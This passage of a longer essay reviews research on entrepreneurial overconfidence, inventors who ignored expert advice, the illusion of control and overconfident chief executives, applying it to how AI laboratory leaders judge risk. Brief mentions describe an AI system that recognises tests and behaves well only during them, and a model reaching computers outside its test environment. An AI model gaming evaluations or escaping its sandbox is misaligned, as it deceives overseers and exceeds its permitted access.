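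People who were still setting up a business were more confident in their skills than owners who had been paying wages or profits for over three and a half years. This is more suspicious, because if practice teaches useful skills, the experienced owners should have been more confident. They may have learned how much there was to know, or the most overconfident beginners may have failed before gaining that much experience.

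Confidence also varied widely between countries. About 55% of people in Hungary and Argentina thought they had the skills needed to start a business, compared with 24% in Sweden and 11% in Japan. Koellinger and colleagues doubted that real ability could differ so much. In the published version of the paper, Koellinger, Minniti and Schade (2007) add that, by an approximate measure, new businesses were less likely to survive in countries where people were more confident.

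This correlation is what one would expect if confidence drew too many people into business. But the sample is only 18 countries, and they differ in other ways that affect survival, such as the stability of their economies. The correlation is also between countries rather than individual founders, so the confident founders within Argentina could have lasted longest without changing the national averages.

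### Effects before and after launch

Whether founders are overconfident is a separate question from whether overconfidence harms their companies. In *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship*, a meta-analysis of 62 studies, Kraft, Guenther and colleagues (2022) examined how overestimation, overplacement and overprecision affect ventures in three phases of development. They found that the effects varied with the type of overconfidence, which helps explain why earlier studies had conflicting results. *The Curse of Overconfidence*, from the Smith School of Business in Canada, appears to summarise the same analysis. It reports that overconfidence did clear harm only after launch, usually in the form of overprecision.

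Åstebro and colleagues describe an experiment by Herz, Schunk and Zehnder that suggests how overprecision might do this. Students and managers ran a virtual ice-cream stand and could keep adjusting an existing strategy or try a new one. The more overprecise players experimented less and made smaller profits, perhaps because they were too sure of what they knew to look for anything better.

The established AI laboratories are well past launch, and overprecision was also the most consistent error across tasks in the baseball-fan experiment. If founder research applies to the laboratories' leaders at all, they are therefore more likely to be too certain than to overrate their own talent. But the meta-analysis is about how ventures perform, and a company could make good profits while its leader is far too certain that its safeguards work.

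### Knowing the odds and entering anyway

Founders might also start companies knowing that they will probably fail, because success would pay so well. Åstebro and colleagues report figures from Hall and Woodward on 22,000 venture-backed American companies founded between 1987 and 2008. In almost three quarters of them, the founders' shares ended up worthless, but a few enormous successes raised the average value of founders' shares to $5.8 million. Someone who cared only about the average might give up a good salary for such a stake, even while expecting to end up with nothing. Hall and Woodward calculate that someone with an ordinary dislike of risk should keep the salaried job.

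This explanation doesn't fit the owners in the 1985 survey well. Someone who knowingly takes a long shot should rate her chances at 2 out of 10, not 10 out of 10. Most of the owners' businesses also offered no such prize. Of the 510,654 American businesses founded in 1996, fewer than 1% had annual sales above $10 million six years later.

Studies disagree on whether founders like risk more than other people do. In Norway, Hvide and Panos found that people who put more of their wealth into shares were more likely to start firms. In China, Holm, Opper and Nee offered 700 entrepreneurs and 200 other people the same choices between safe and risky payments of real money, and found no difference between the groups. The Chinese entrepreneurs were more willing to compete when skill decided the result, but they did not overplace themselves more than the others did, so they may just have liked competing.

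Other founders may accept low pay because they enjoy the work or the independence. Hamilton estimated that the median American who had been in business for ten years earned 35% less than he could have as an employee. In an experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, people gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to have their pay depend on their own answers rather than a partner's. A taste for independence could explain why someone keeps a struggling shop open for years, but not why she would call it certain to succeed, unless by success she means keeping it open.

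Åstebro and colleagues find no "smoking gun" for any of these explanations. They suggest that the mix may differ by industry, with independence mattering more to small business owners, and overconfidence or a taste for risk mattering more at the technological frontier. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to assume that shop owners and the founders of AI laboratories have the same motives.

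They also suggest that excess entry may be good for society. By some estimates, more than 90% of the benefits of breakthrough innovations go to people other than the inventors and their backers. If so, the public gains when founders take bets that are bad for the founders themselves. This holds only if the effects on other people are mostly good, which may not be true of AI.

### An outside-view adjustment

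Suppose that the founder of a small business puts her chances of success at 90%. A listener who wants to adjust this figure needs to know *b*, the share of similar businesses that succeed, and *m*, the average odds that founders of such businesses give themselves. He also needs *v*, the number of percentage points by which the real chance of success rises, on average, with each extra point of stated confidence. For a founder who states odds of *s*, the adjusted estimate is

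*b* + *v* × (*s* − *m*)

About half of new American businesses survive for six years, so let *b* be 50%. Let *m* be 81%, the average in the 1985 survey. The link between confidence and preparation in that survey was very weak, so let *v* be 0.2. The estimate is then

50% + 0.2 × (90% − 81%) = 51.8%

The founder's confidence has added less than two points, because most founders are nearly as confident as she is. Even if *v* were 1, the estimate would rise only to 59%. (These numbers are for illustration. The value of *v* is invented, and the other two figures come from different groups of businesses.)

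If she instead runs a technology company with venture capital, and *m* and *v* stay the same, *b* falls to 25%, because founders' shares ended up with some value in only about a quarter of such companies. The estimate then falls to 26.8%. Changing her reference class has cut it almost in half, even though her own statement is the same.

The measure of success has also changed, from whether the business stays open to whether the founder ends up with something of value. Cooper and colleagues mention that high-technology firms seemed to survive more often than most new businesses. That is compatible with Hall and Woodward's figures, because a company can survive or find a buyer and still leave its founder with nothing. Founders who wanted to sound safe could therefore cite survival rates, even though critics could point to founders whose shares were worthless.

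*Biased Calibration* reports that reference values made overplacement worse among people who were starting ventures, so giving founders such figures may not make them more realistic.

### Which class suits a frontier AI laboratory

Venture-backed companies are a better reference class than small businesses in general for judging the commercial prospects of a new AI laboratory. Most small firms use no new technology and don't plan to grow, while a new laboratory usually raises outside money to develop a new technology, and its backers hope for a rare and enormous success.

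Startup failure rates fit a laboratory less well as it grows. A company that already sells its models to millions of people has got past the point where most startups fail, so the failure rate from founding onward overstates its risk. Other laboratories belong to large corporations and never had to survive as separate firms. A laboratory that is building huge data centres might have more in common with builders of power stations, whose usual problems are delays and cost overruns. Comparing frontier laboratories only with one another would avoid these mismatches, but they are too few and too new to give a reliable rate.

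None of these classes shows how likely a laboratory is to cause harm. A laboratory that runs out of money is less likely to build a dangerous system, so a leader who overrates his company's commercial prospects may also overrate its chance of causing a catastrophe. Judging his safeguards requires the record of other hazardous technologies, and people disagree about which ones are similar to AI. Flying became safer as engineers learned from crashes, for example, but anyone who expects the first serious AI accident to leave no survivors will reject the comparison.

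## Inventors who carried on after being advised to stop

The shop owners in the 1985 survey rated their chances without an expert to contradict them. The economist Thomas Åstebro has studied Canadian inventors who did hear from an expert. Most of them worked on their own rather than for a company, and they paid the Inventor's Assistance Program in Waterloo, Ontario, to assess their ideas. The program advised about three quarters of them to stop, and roughly half of those carried on. Their decisions help test whether good advice corrects an overconfident founder.

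### How the programme graded ideas

The programme opened in 1976 and had assessed more than 13,000 ideas by 2000. The successful ones included a milk container, a toilet tissue holder and a padded T-shirt for hockey players. According to Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, an inventor filled in a questionnaire and sent whatever sketches, test reports or patent applications he had. The 1995 fee of about US$185 covered half of the programme's expenses, and the Canadian government paid the rest. By the time of the assessment, the average client had spent 6,625 Canadian dollars on his idea.

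An analyst, usually an engineer, compared the idea with similar ones in the programme's files and rated it on 37 criteria, including production, demand, competition and risk. The analyst then chose an overall grade from A to E by judgment rather than by formula, and colleagues reviewed it at a meeting. The process took five to seven hours. Ideas with a critical flaw usually got a D or an E. A D typically meant that similar products were already on sale, and an E meant that the idea had a technical fault the analysts thought nobody could correct.

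Åstebro later had former clients surveyed by telephone about whether they had ever sold the invention. The table gives Åstebro and Koehler's results for 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993. It also shows how many clients from 1977 to 1993 followed the advice, using figures from Cummer (1998) in *Commercializing Inventions*. Cummer was chief executive of the centre that ran the programme.

| Grade | Advice | Reached the market | Median return if it did | Followed the advice |
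|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Develop the idea | 71% | 26% (A and B combined) | 91% |
| B | May go ahead, but collect more data | 24% | 26% (A and B combined) | 83% |
| C | Go ahead, but expect modest returns | 20% | −13.2% | 79% |
| D | Doubtful, further development not recommended | 4% | −28.5% | 49% |
| E | Stop | 1% | Not applicable | 59% |

Low grades were a reliable bad sign. Only 15 of the 411 ideas graded D or E reached the market, which meant only that the inventor had sold something. The success rate for the top grade is much less certain because it comes from 28 ideas. It is 25% in Cummer's figures for the longer period. Åstebro and Koehler also examined 465 ideas from 1994 to 2001, but only two of those got an A, and neither reached the market.

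The advice could have been self-fulfilling, as Åstebro and Koehler recognise, because an idea can't reach the market if its inventor gives up after receiving a D. Cummer's figures allow a rough correction. Of 657 inventors with a D, about 335 ignored the advice, and 27 sold something. If nobody who followed the advice made a sale, the success rate among those who carried on was about 8%, twice the rate for all D ideas. For an E, the same calculation gives between 4% and 5%. These are still poor odds, but an inventor estimating his chances if he persisted should have used the higher figures.

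The analysts also made a mistake, known as reference-class neglect. They searched their files for a few past ideas that resembled the new one, but did not count how often past ideas had succeeded. Åstebro and Koehler found that the analysts ranked ideas well but expected too many of them to succeed. Of the 148 ideas graded A, B or C, 103 never reached the market. The senior analyst guessed that less than 10% of all ideas succeeded, which was roughly right, but the procedure gave analysts no way to use that rate when grading a particular idea.

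### What persistence cost and what it earned

*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) found that 29% of inventors who were advised to stop kept spending money on their project, and 51% kept spending time on it. The sample was 780 Canadian inventors, according to *Ideas Aren't Everything*, a magazine article in The Long and Short.

Inventors who kept spending time on their inventions were not always defying the advice to stop. The programme's reports identified the critical problems and suggested that anyone who wanted to proceed should deal with those first. An inventor who spends a few evenings redesigning a faulty latch is taking the report seriously and risks very little. The 29% who kept spending money are better evidence of people overruling an expert.

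The advice probably changed some minds. In Cummer's figures, between 79% and 91% of inventors with one of the top three grades went ahead as advised, compared with 51% of those with a D and 41% of those with an E, who had been advised to stop. Part of this difference may have arisen without the advice, since some inventors with weak ideas could presumably see the weakness for themselves. These inventors had also asked and paid for an opinion, so founders who never ask for one might be harder to persuade.

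The main source on earnings is Åstebro's *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003), which covers 1,091 inventions. He calculated the internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which later income is worth as much as the money invested. Someone who had invested in all 1,091 would have earned 11.4% a year before tax, more than a safe investment pays but less than the long-run return on high-risk securities or early-stage venture capital funds.

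An inventor with a single idea had much worse prospects. Only 7% to 9% of the inventions reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60% lost money, while six returned more than 1,400%. So only about 30 of the 1,091 inventors at least broke even, and a handful of them earned most of the money. The table shows that even when a D idea reached the market, it typically lost money.

About 26 of the 40 ideas from 1994 to 2001 that reached the market had received a D, so most of that period's new products would not exist if every client had followed the programme's advice. This is mainly because the programme had by then given a D to 383 of the 465 ideas, and about 7% of those 383 reached the market.

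### Optimism, long shots and money already spent

Inventors might carry on because they expect too much, because they like a small chance of a huge payoff, or because they can't bear to write off what they have spent. The 2007 study measured the inventors' overconfidence and optimism, then compared these traits and past spending with what each inventor did after the advice.

After being advised to stop, optimists spent 166% more than comparable pessimists, or $2,660 for every $1,000 a pessimist spent. The inventors were more overconfident in their own judgment than the general population, but this overconfidence made no difference. *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, a thesis by Adomdza, one of the study's co-authors, reports the same contrast among clients of a Canadian evaluation agency and adds that the illusion of control also had an effect. The thesis probably used much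 the same clients, so it shouldn't count as a separate confirmation.

This result matters for the AI argument because optimism bias can concern things other than one's own skill. If optimism is what keeps people going after bad news, the error could more easily extend from a product's sales to the chance of a catastrophe, although nobody asked the inventors to judge a danger to the public.

Inventors who had spent more before the advice also tended to spend more after it, and those who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza attribute this to sunk-cost bias, in which people keep spending because of money they can't recover. But sensible people can show the same pattern. Someone who has paid for a mould and a prototype may need only a little more to finish, and a rich inventor will tend to spend more than a poor one both before and after the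 advice. A survey can't easily rule out these explanations.

One explanation Åstebro raised in the 2003 study was that inventors like long shots, which resembles the large-prize explanation of why people found companies. Åstebro and Simons (2003), in *Innovation Exit*, tested this indirectly by looking at which inventors later withdrew their products. They reasoned that uncertainty about development costs should not affect withdrawal, because an inventor who is already selling has paid those costs. But if inventors are too optimistic about uncertain projects, or enjoy the risk, they will launch more of them that should not have been launched, and more of those will fail. Greater uncertainty about development was associated with more withdrawals. The inventors did take economics into account, since they were less likely to withdraw products that could command a high price, but they seemed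 to launch some products that a cautious, unbiased person wouldn't.

That test cannot separate excessive optimism from a taste for risk. Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2015) tried to separate them in *Skewness seeking*, using a laboratory experiment in which students and mature executives chose between lotteries. Both groups took more risk when a lottery offered a small chance of a large prize. The researchers considered three possible explanations, namely a love of risk, optimism, and a tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and found no role for a love of risk.

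The studies favour optimism as the explanation, although the lottery players were not inventors. The inventors may still have exaggerated small probabilities. Someone who treats a 1% chance of a fortune as if it were 5% might do the same with a 1% chance of disaster, and so fear it too much, whereas an optimist would tend to fear it too little.

### A model in which every founder is the exception

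The returns to Canadian inventors suggest that persisting after bad news is mostly a waste. Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026) partly defend such persistence in *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)*. In their mathematical model, many identical founders each search for a valuable discovery. The value of a founder's current project moves up and down at random, with no tendency to improve, and she pays for as long as she keeps searching. She can stop at any time and use the best version she has found so far.

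Every founder wrongly believes that her own project tends to improve. She knows that the other founders believe the same about theirs, and thinks they are mistaken. This differs from reference group neglect, because she considers her rivals and correctly predicts the distribution of their results. Telling her about founder overconfidence would be useless, because she already believes that it describes everyone else.

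Since she can always return to her best version, a founder does not quit just because the current one is poor. She quits when it has fallen too far below the best. Founders in the full model also care about their rank, which makes them hold out longer. Leaving that out, the fall that makes a founder quit is

*d* = *s*² × ln(*c* / (*c* − *m*)) / (2*m*)

where *m* is the rate of progress she imagines, *c* is the cost of continuing for one unit of time, and *s* is the volatility of the project. The formula requires *m* to be smaller than *c*, because a founder who expects progress to outrun its cost would never stop.

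For a realist, whose *m* is close to zero, *d* approaches *s*² / (2*c*). If *s* and *c* are both 1, she quits after a fall of 0.50. A founder who imagines progress of 0.5 waits for a fall of 0.69, and one who imagines 0.9 waits for 1.28. The three projects are in fact equally good, and the founders differ only in how much bad news they tolerate before quitting.

More patience produces better discoveries. Howes and colleagues prove that greater optimism raises the whole distribution of founders' best finds and increases its variance. In the version without rank, the average best find equals *d*, so it rises from 0.50 to 1.28 as *m* goes from zero to 0.9. The median founder's best find rises from 0.35 to 0.89, while the level that only the top 1% reach rises from 2.30 to 5.89, a gain more than six times as large.

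"Output" in this model means the value of what founders find, before subtracting the cost of searching. In the version without rank, the average search lasts *d*² / *s*² units of time, so the value left after that cost is easy to calculate.

| Imagined progress, *m* | Average best find | Average cost of searching | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
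| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.64 | −0.36 |

In the model, slight optimism does founders little harm, but strong optimism ruins them on average, even as their discoveries improve. This is consistent with the Canadian evidence, because inventors who persist can bring more products to market and still lose money.

Howes and colleagues also compare countries. Countries with more entrepreneurs tend to be more unequal, and the share of people who believe they have the ability to start a business predicts entrepreneurship better than measures of risk tolerance do. These are correlations among about 50 countries at most, so they are weak evidence that optimism causes the inequality. They also use relative measures of inequality, such as the ratio of high to low incomes. In the version of the model without rank, optimism multiplies every founder's result by the same factor, which would leave those measures unchanged.

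### When the warning concerns harm to others

As with excess entry, the best argument for deluded founders is that other people benefit from what they find. Suppose that each discovery is worth as much to the public as to its founder, and that *s* and *c* are still 1. Founders should then search until they have fallen 1 below their best point, which is twice the drop at which a realist would stop. A founder who imagines progress of about 0.8 would do this by accident. She would lose nearly everything she could have gained, but the public would get the right amount of searching.

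If searching instead harms other people, the same reasoning favours quitting earlier. The model of Howes and colleagues contains no such harm, so its case for optimism does not cover this situation. Suppose that each unit of search harms outsiders as much as it costs the founder, and that her discoveries bring them no benefit. She should then quit after a fall of only 0.25. Even a realist who ignores the harm to outsiders searches for too long, and that harm exactly cancels her gain of 0.25. At an imagined progress of 0.9, founders and outsiders together lose an average of 1.99. (Both examples are extensions of the model with invented values.) A frontier AI laboratory could bring both benefits and harms, and the model cannot determine which would be larger.

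The model also assumes that the founder can return to her best version, so she loses only the time she spent on a bad turn. This is much less plausible for an AI company. An inventor whose new latch fails can go back to the old one, but a company that has released a dangerous system may be unable to undo the damage. Steady harm like that in the example would at least build up slowly enough for someone to notice, whereas a single irreversible accident would give a founder no series of setbacks from which to judge when to quit.

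A laboratory leader may also have a better excuse for rejecting a warning than an inventor has for rejecting a D grade. Åstebro could check the programme's grades against hundreds of outcomes, and the low ones usually proved right. Nobody has a comparable record for warnings of an AI catastrophe, so a leader can reasonably question how much the person giving the warning knows. A leader might also take a warning about strangers' lives more seriously than inventors took one about their own savings. The way AI laboratories have acted after incidents is better evidence on this point than the Canadian surveys.

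Cummer writes that the centre considered advising inventors more firmly to stop, but worried that people who simply gave up would miss lessons they could use later. That is a good reason to let someone lose his own money on a meat tenderness tester, but not to tolerate persistence when the losses would fall on other people.

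## How a sense of control lowers perceived risk

Adomdza's thesis linked inventors' persistence to both optimism and the illusion of control. This illusion could carry over to safety more easily than most founder errors, because people can feel in charge of preventing accidents as well as making sales. If feeling in control makes a danger seem smaller, people who build AI systems may be too calm about what their systems could do.

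### Langer's lottery tickets

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control in 1975. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her best-known experiment, in which office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Langer let 27 people choose their card and gave 26 others a card that matched one of those chosen. Just before the draw, she offered to buy the tickets back. The people who had chosen their own asked for an average of $8.67, while the others asked for $1.96.

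All the tickets were equally likely to win, so choosing one didn't improve the odds. If people set their prices only by their chances of winning, the choosers were behaving as though their odds were more than four times as good. Langer argued that people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance involves choice, competition, familiar things or active involvement. In another experiment, some people learned their three lottery numbers over successive days and others all at once. When Langer offered to swap their tickets for ones in a lottery with better odds, 64% of the first group refused, compared with 32% of the second.

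But someone may ask a high price for a card without expecting it to win. A man who picked his favourite player may want to keep the card, or he may dread selling it and then seeing it win. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave students lottery tickets and offered a small payment to anyone who would swap for another ticket. Fewer than half agreed, while over 90% agreed to the same offer for pens. Further tests ruled out a belief that their own tickets were more likely to win, and suggested that the students feared regret.

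### Replications since 2020

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested the effect of choice in 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In the first nine, participants either chose or were given dice numbers, colours on a roulette wheel or identical-looking chocolates. Choosing didn't make them feel luckier, bet more or expect a tastier chocolate.

The researchers then checked that their measures could detect a real difference. When every number had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet an average of 18 cents. When the numbers had different chances, so that choosing did help, choosers bet 25 cents and the others bet 20.

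In experiments where a prize was hidden in one of several boxes, people who chose their box rated their chance of winning slightly higher than people who were assigned one. With three boxes, the averages were 35.6% and 32.1%. This gap could arise even if choosing changed nobody's mind. Suppose a few people already believe the middle box is luckier. If they can choose, they take it and report good odds, but if the experimenter assigns the boxes, most of them get a different one. Further tests supported this explanation, and most participants in these experiments rated their box no better or worse than chance.

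*Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the three-box experiment with 3,064 Americans and counted how many failed to give the boxes equal odds. The figure was 22.0% among people who had chosen a box, 22.2% among those who had received one at random, and 20.7% among those who answered before choosing or receiving one. Superstitious people, such as those who trusted horoscopes, were more likely to give unequal odds.

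Clark and Wohl accept that choice alone changes very little, but they think the new experiments may test only a simplified version of Langer's idea. Real lottery players often pick family birthdays because they already think those numbers are special, and choice is only one of the features that Langer said could mislead people. The evidence is somewhat better for early success, another possible source of the illusion. In a 1975 experiment, Langer and Jane Roth had people predict 30 coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everyone was right half the time. Those who got most of their correct answers early overestimated their total and expected to do better in future. Eben and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, replicated the result online, though the effect was smaller than they expected. A second attempt had mixed results, according to *Heads I win, tails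 it's chance*, a page from FORRT, an open-science project that tracks replications.

Given these findings, putting someone in charge of an AI system probably doesn't, by itself, make him think it is safe. But people who already believe they can control powerful AI may be more willing to build it, just as people who favour the middle box choose it. Early success could also mislead a laboratory into crediting its safeguards when its first few models cause no serious accidents, even if those models were too weak to do much damage.

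### From felt control to starting a company

Researchers have used the illusion of control to explain why people who don't seem to enjoy risk start risky companies. In *Cognitive biases, risk perception and venture formation*, Simon, Houghton and Aquino (2000) had 191 MBA students read a case about a decision to start a business. The students then answered a questionnaire about how risky the venture seemed and whether they would start it, which also measured three biases, including the illusion of control. Students with a stronger illusion of control saw less risk, as did students who drew firm conclusions from a few examples. Simon and colleagues tentatively concluded that people start ventures because they fail to see the risks, not because they knowingly accept them.

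Keh, Foo and Lim (2002), in *Opportunity Evaluation under Risky Conditions*, asked entrepreneurs how they judged a business opportunity. Their judgments were related to the illusion of control and reliance on small samples, and perceived risk appeared to link these biases to how attractive they found the opportunity. The study also measured overconfidence and a tendency to underestimate how long plans take, but its main findings concerned the first two biases. Kannadhasan, Aramvalarthan and Kumar (2014) surveyed 136 postgraduates who had discussed a business case in class. The illusion of control was linked to willingness to start a venture, both through perceived risk and independently of it.

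In the proposed sequence, a woman who feels that she can win over customers sees less risk in opening a shop, which makes her more willing to open it. But questionnaire answers can fit this sequence without showing that the steps occur in that order.

Suppose that the correlation between felt control and perceived risk is −0.4, and the correlation between perceived risk and willingness to start is −0.5. If felt control affects willingness only by changing perceived risk, and the relationships are straight lines, the correlation between felt control and willingness should be

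(−0.4) × (−0.5) = 0.2

The reverse order predicts exactly the same number. Someone who has fallen in love with the idea of a shop may play down its risks, and then feel in control because so little seems likely to go wrong. The three correlations would be identical. (They are invented for the example.)

The answers also can't show whether a particular person's sense of control is an illusion. A student who has run two shops may say that she could make a third succeed, and she may be right. To find out, researchers would need to compare what she thinks she controls with what she actually controls.

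Busenitz (1999), in *Entrepreneurial Risk and Strategic Decision Making*, compared founders with managers in large organisations. The founders were more overconfident and more willing to generalise from small samples. Earlier studies had mostly found that founders like risk no more than other people do, so Busenitz argued that these biases lead founders to perceive less risk. This is plausible, but the comparison found a difference in the biases, not in perceived risk.

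#### Experiments that change the sense of control

An experiment can establish the direction of causation by giving some people a sense of control and withholding it from others. *Click’n’Roll*, an economics paper, reports a test in which participants chose how much financial risk to take. Some could take part in the process that determined the outcome, though this gave them no real influence over it. They took no more risk than the others.

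A medical experiment provides more favourable evidence. Clark and Wohl describe patients with panic disorder who breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. Some had a dial that supposedly lowered the concentration. The dial did nothing, but the patients who had it felt less anxious and had fewer panic symptoms.

This study is closer to the AI question than a lottery is, because the patients faced a threat rather than a prize. It shows that a false belief in control can make people less afraid. But the researchers had told the patients that the dial worked, so they had good reason to believe it. The patients also reported how anxious they felt, not how likely they thought harm was. An engineer who trusts a faulty shutdown switch might likewise feel calmer yet still estimate the odds of an accident sensibly.

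### Traders and managers

In 2003, Mark Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues published a study of traders in London investment banks that avoided the main weakness of the questionnaires. Each trader watched a line move across a computer screen, much like a share price, and tried to raise it by pressing three keys. The researchers told the traders that the line moved partly at random and that the keys might have some effect. The keys had no effect, so any success the traders claimed was an illusion.

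The researchers compared these claims with the traders' performance at work. Traders who thought they had done more to raise the line scored lower on analysis, risk management and contribution to profits, and they earned less. The risk management result is the most relevant to AI because it links a measured illusion to how well professionals handle danger in their jobs. This link is still a correlation, and weak traders may have been worse at noticing patterns, which would make them more likely both to misread the screen and to do badly at work. The losses they risked were also financial, although some of the money belonged to other people.

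Managers may also use the word "risk" in a way that assumes some control. James March and Zur Shapira reported in 1987 that managers distinguish taking risks from gambling. Managers think they can improve their odds through skill and better information, whereas a gambler accepts the odds. Busenitz cites this work as part of the evidence that people rarely make decisions by calculating the risk and return of each option and comparing them.

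This distinction is often sensible. A builder who checks the ground before digging does reduce the chance of a collapse. But when an AI executive calls his company's risk manageable, he may have estimated the danger by assuming, without saying so, that his staff will find any fault and fix it in time. A listener should ask how likely that is, and whether the executive's estimate already includes the chance that they fail.

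### People who really do have control

Moore and Healy found that people with a lot of control tend to underestimate it, which is a serious objection. Klusowski and colleagues cite work by Gino, Sharek and Moore that explains apparent illusions of control by people's tendency to estimate their control as closer to the middle than it is. If laboratory leaders have a lot of control over their systems, they may be more frightened than they should be.

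The pattern can arise in the same way as the quiz-takers' errors about their scores. Suppose that an engineer expected to have 50% control, and that her estimate gives this expectation a weight of 0.4 and her actual control a weight of 0.6. If she really has 10%, she will estimate 26%. If she has 90%, she will estimate 74%. (These figures are invented too.)

One reply is that real control doesn't always lead to modesty. Clark and Wohl point out that poker players, sports bettors and stock traders can influence their results but still tend to overestimate their skill. Another is that a laboratory may have a lot of control over one danger and very little over another. Its engineers can test whether a chatbot refuses to give bomb-making instructions, then change its training and test it again. They may have much less control over a system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them.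 If so, they could worry too much about the chatbot's answers and too little about the hidden behaviour, which could do far more harm.

Knowing the odds would help but might not be enough. When researchers in Poland repeated another of Langer's experiments in 2020, telling participants the exact chance of winning reduced the illusion without removing it. Nobody can give an AI developer an exact chance of disaster. Simon and colleagues suggest that entrepreneurs seek outside advice or appoint someone to argue against a plan. That seems more practical for a laboratory, if the critic has access to the evidence and the leader listens.

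### A prediction about AI laboratories

If a sense of control lowers perceived risk, laboratory leaders should underrate risks more when they think their own engineering controls them than when they attribute them to rivals or people who misuse AI. For example, a leader might underestimate the risk of his own model evading its safeguards but judge the danger from a competitor's model fairly well.

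Surveys have found a similar pattern among drivers, who think they are much less likely to run into the car in front than to be hit from behind. Nearly every such crash involves one driver who hits and one who is hit, so the two risks must be about equal across all drivers. Drivers as a group are therefore misjudging at least one of the risks, and they give the lower estimate to the crash they feel able to prevent.

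It isn't enough to show that leaders rate their own systems as safer, because some of those systems may be safer. The test has to compare what leaders expect with what happens. Let *p* be the average probability that they give to a kind of incident, and *f* the proportion of cases in which it occurs. The prediction is that

*f*<sub>own</sub> / *p*<sub>own</sub> > *f*<sub>others</sub> / *p*<sub>others</sub>

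Suppose that leaders give each of their own models a 2% chance of causing a certain kind of accident within a year, and 6% of the models cause one. The leaders have underestimated the risk by a factor of three. If they give each of their rivals' models a 10% chance and 12% cause one, they have underestimated that risk by a factor of only 1.2. The prediction would hold even though the leaders were right that their own models were safer.

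The pull towards the middle could produce the opposite result. Suppose a leader has 60% control over his own systems and 10% over his rivals', but expected 50% in both cases. If he gives his expectation a weight of 0.4, he will estimate his control at 56% over his own systems and 26% over his rivals'. He slightly underrates his control over his own systems and greatly overrates his control over his rivals', so he should be too calm about his rivals. The original prediction holds only if he starts with much higher expectations for his own systems. If he expected 90% control over his own systems and 10% over his rivals', his estimates would be 72% and 10%, and he would be too calm only about his own systems.

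#### Data that would test it

Researchers could ask the leaders of several laboratories to forecast the same clearly defined incidents at every laboratory, including their own. One incident could be a model reaching computers outside its test environment, as happened in 2026, and another could be criminals using a model in an attack that causes more than a stated amount of damage. The forecasts should be confidential, since leaders have commercial reasons to sound calm about their own products in public. An independent group would record what happened.

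Each laboratory would then have a forecast from its own leader and several from its rivals. If leaders consistently gave their own laboratories better odds than rivals did, some of the forecasts would have to be wrong. Only the results could show whose, because leaders might know about good safeguards that outsiders can't see. There are few frontier laboratories and serious incidents are uncommon, so collecting enough results could take years.

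A gap might also come from overplacement, if leaders simply think their staff are better than everyone else's. Asking the staff could help separate the two explanations. Engineers who operate a safeguard may be as proud of the company as colleagues who work on something else, but they should feel more in control of that safeguard. If they also underrate the chance that it will fail more than their colleagues do, a sense of control becomes a better explanation. A stronger study would randomly choose half of the engineers to describe how they would stop an accident before they estimate its likelihood, to test whether thinking about control changes the estimate.

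Even a clear result would mostly concern small incidents. Leaders who regularly see such incidents may learn to judge them well but still be badly wrong about a disaster that has never happened.

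## Overconfident chief executives of large companies

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied the chief executives of large American companies, whose jobs are more like a laboratory leader's than the jobs of shop owners or lone inventors are. Chief executives rarely have time for psychological tests, so Malmendier and Tate looked at what the executives did with their own money.

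### What a held option reveals

Many companies pay their executives partly in stock options. An option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company granted the option. If that price was $100 and the share now trades at $140, the executive can buy the share, sell it and keep $40. Options typically last ten years, and executives can usually start using them after about four years.

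Malmendier and Tate (2015) explain in *Behavioral CEOs* that an executive has good reason to exercise her stock options before they expire. Her pay and reputation already depend on the company, and she is not allowed to sell the options or bet against its shares. Unless she likes risk, she should exercise the options once they are worth enough and invest the money elsewhere.

Suppose that a chief executive can make $4 million by exercising her options today and has $2 million in other savings. If she waits a year, the options will be worth either $7 million or $1 million, so she will have $9 million or $3 million in total instead of a certain $6 million. Malmendier and Tate assume a degree of risk aversion at which a person tries to make the average of 1/*W*² as small as possible, where *W* is her wealth. If *p* is the chance that the share price rises, she should wait only if

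*p*/9² + (1 − *p*)/3² < 1/6²

This requires *p* to be above 84%. At even odds, waiting is worth no more to her than a certain $4 million. If the options are for 100,000 shares at $100 each, an 84% chance means that she expects the share price to rise from $140 to about $161, or 15%. (The sums are invented.)

Malmendier and Tate classify a chief executive as overconfident, or a "Longholder", if he ever entered the final year of an option still holding it, with the share price at least 40% above the exercise price. For the median option that executives held to the end, the share price was 253% above the exercise price.

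The measure is meant to capture an executive's overestimation of the value he can create. But he might also hold his options because he expects a boom in his industry, which would be optimism bias, and the measure can't distinguish between the two.

### Investment and acquisitions

Malmendier and Tate predict that an overconfident executive will invest too much when her company has plenty of cash, but may invest too little when she would have to sell shares to raise it. An executive who overrates her company's future will also think its shares are underpriced. If she believes a share is worth $125 and investors will pay only $100, selling a million new shares looks to her like giving away about $25 million. She may reject a good project to avoid that loss.

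Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, found evidence of overconfidence among the chief executives of Forbes 500 companies. When cash flow rose or fell, overconfident executives changed their companies' investment more than other executives did, particularly at companies that depended on selling shares to raise money.

The effect was modest when they repeated the test on data from 1996 to 2012, and it lost statistical significance when they measured cash flow and investment in the same year, as many earlier studies had done. They got stronger results from the credit crunch that began in August 2007. Among companies with a lot of debt to replace in 2008, those with overconfident executives cut investment more than the others did. The gap was statistically significant in six of eight comparisons, although each comparison covered fewer than 100 companies.

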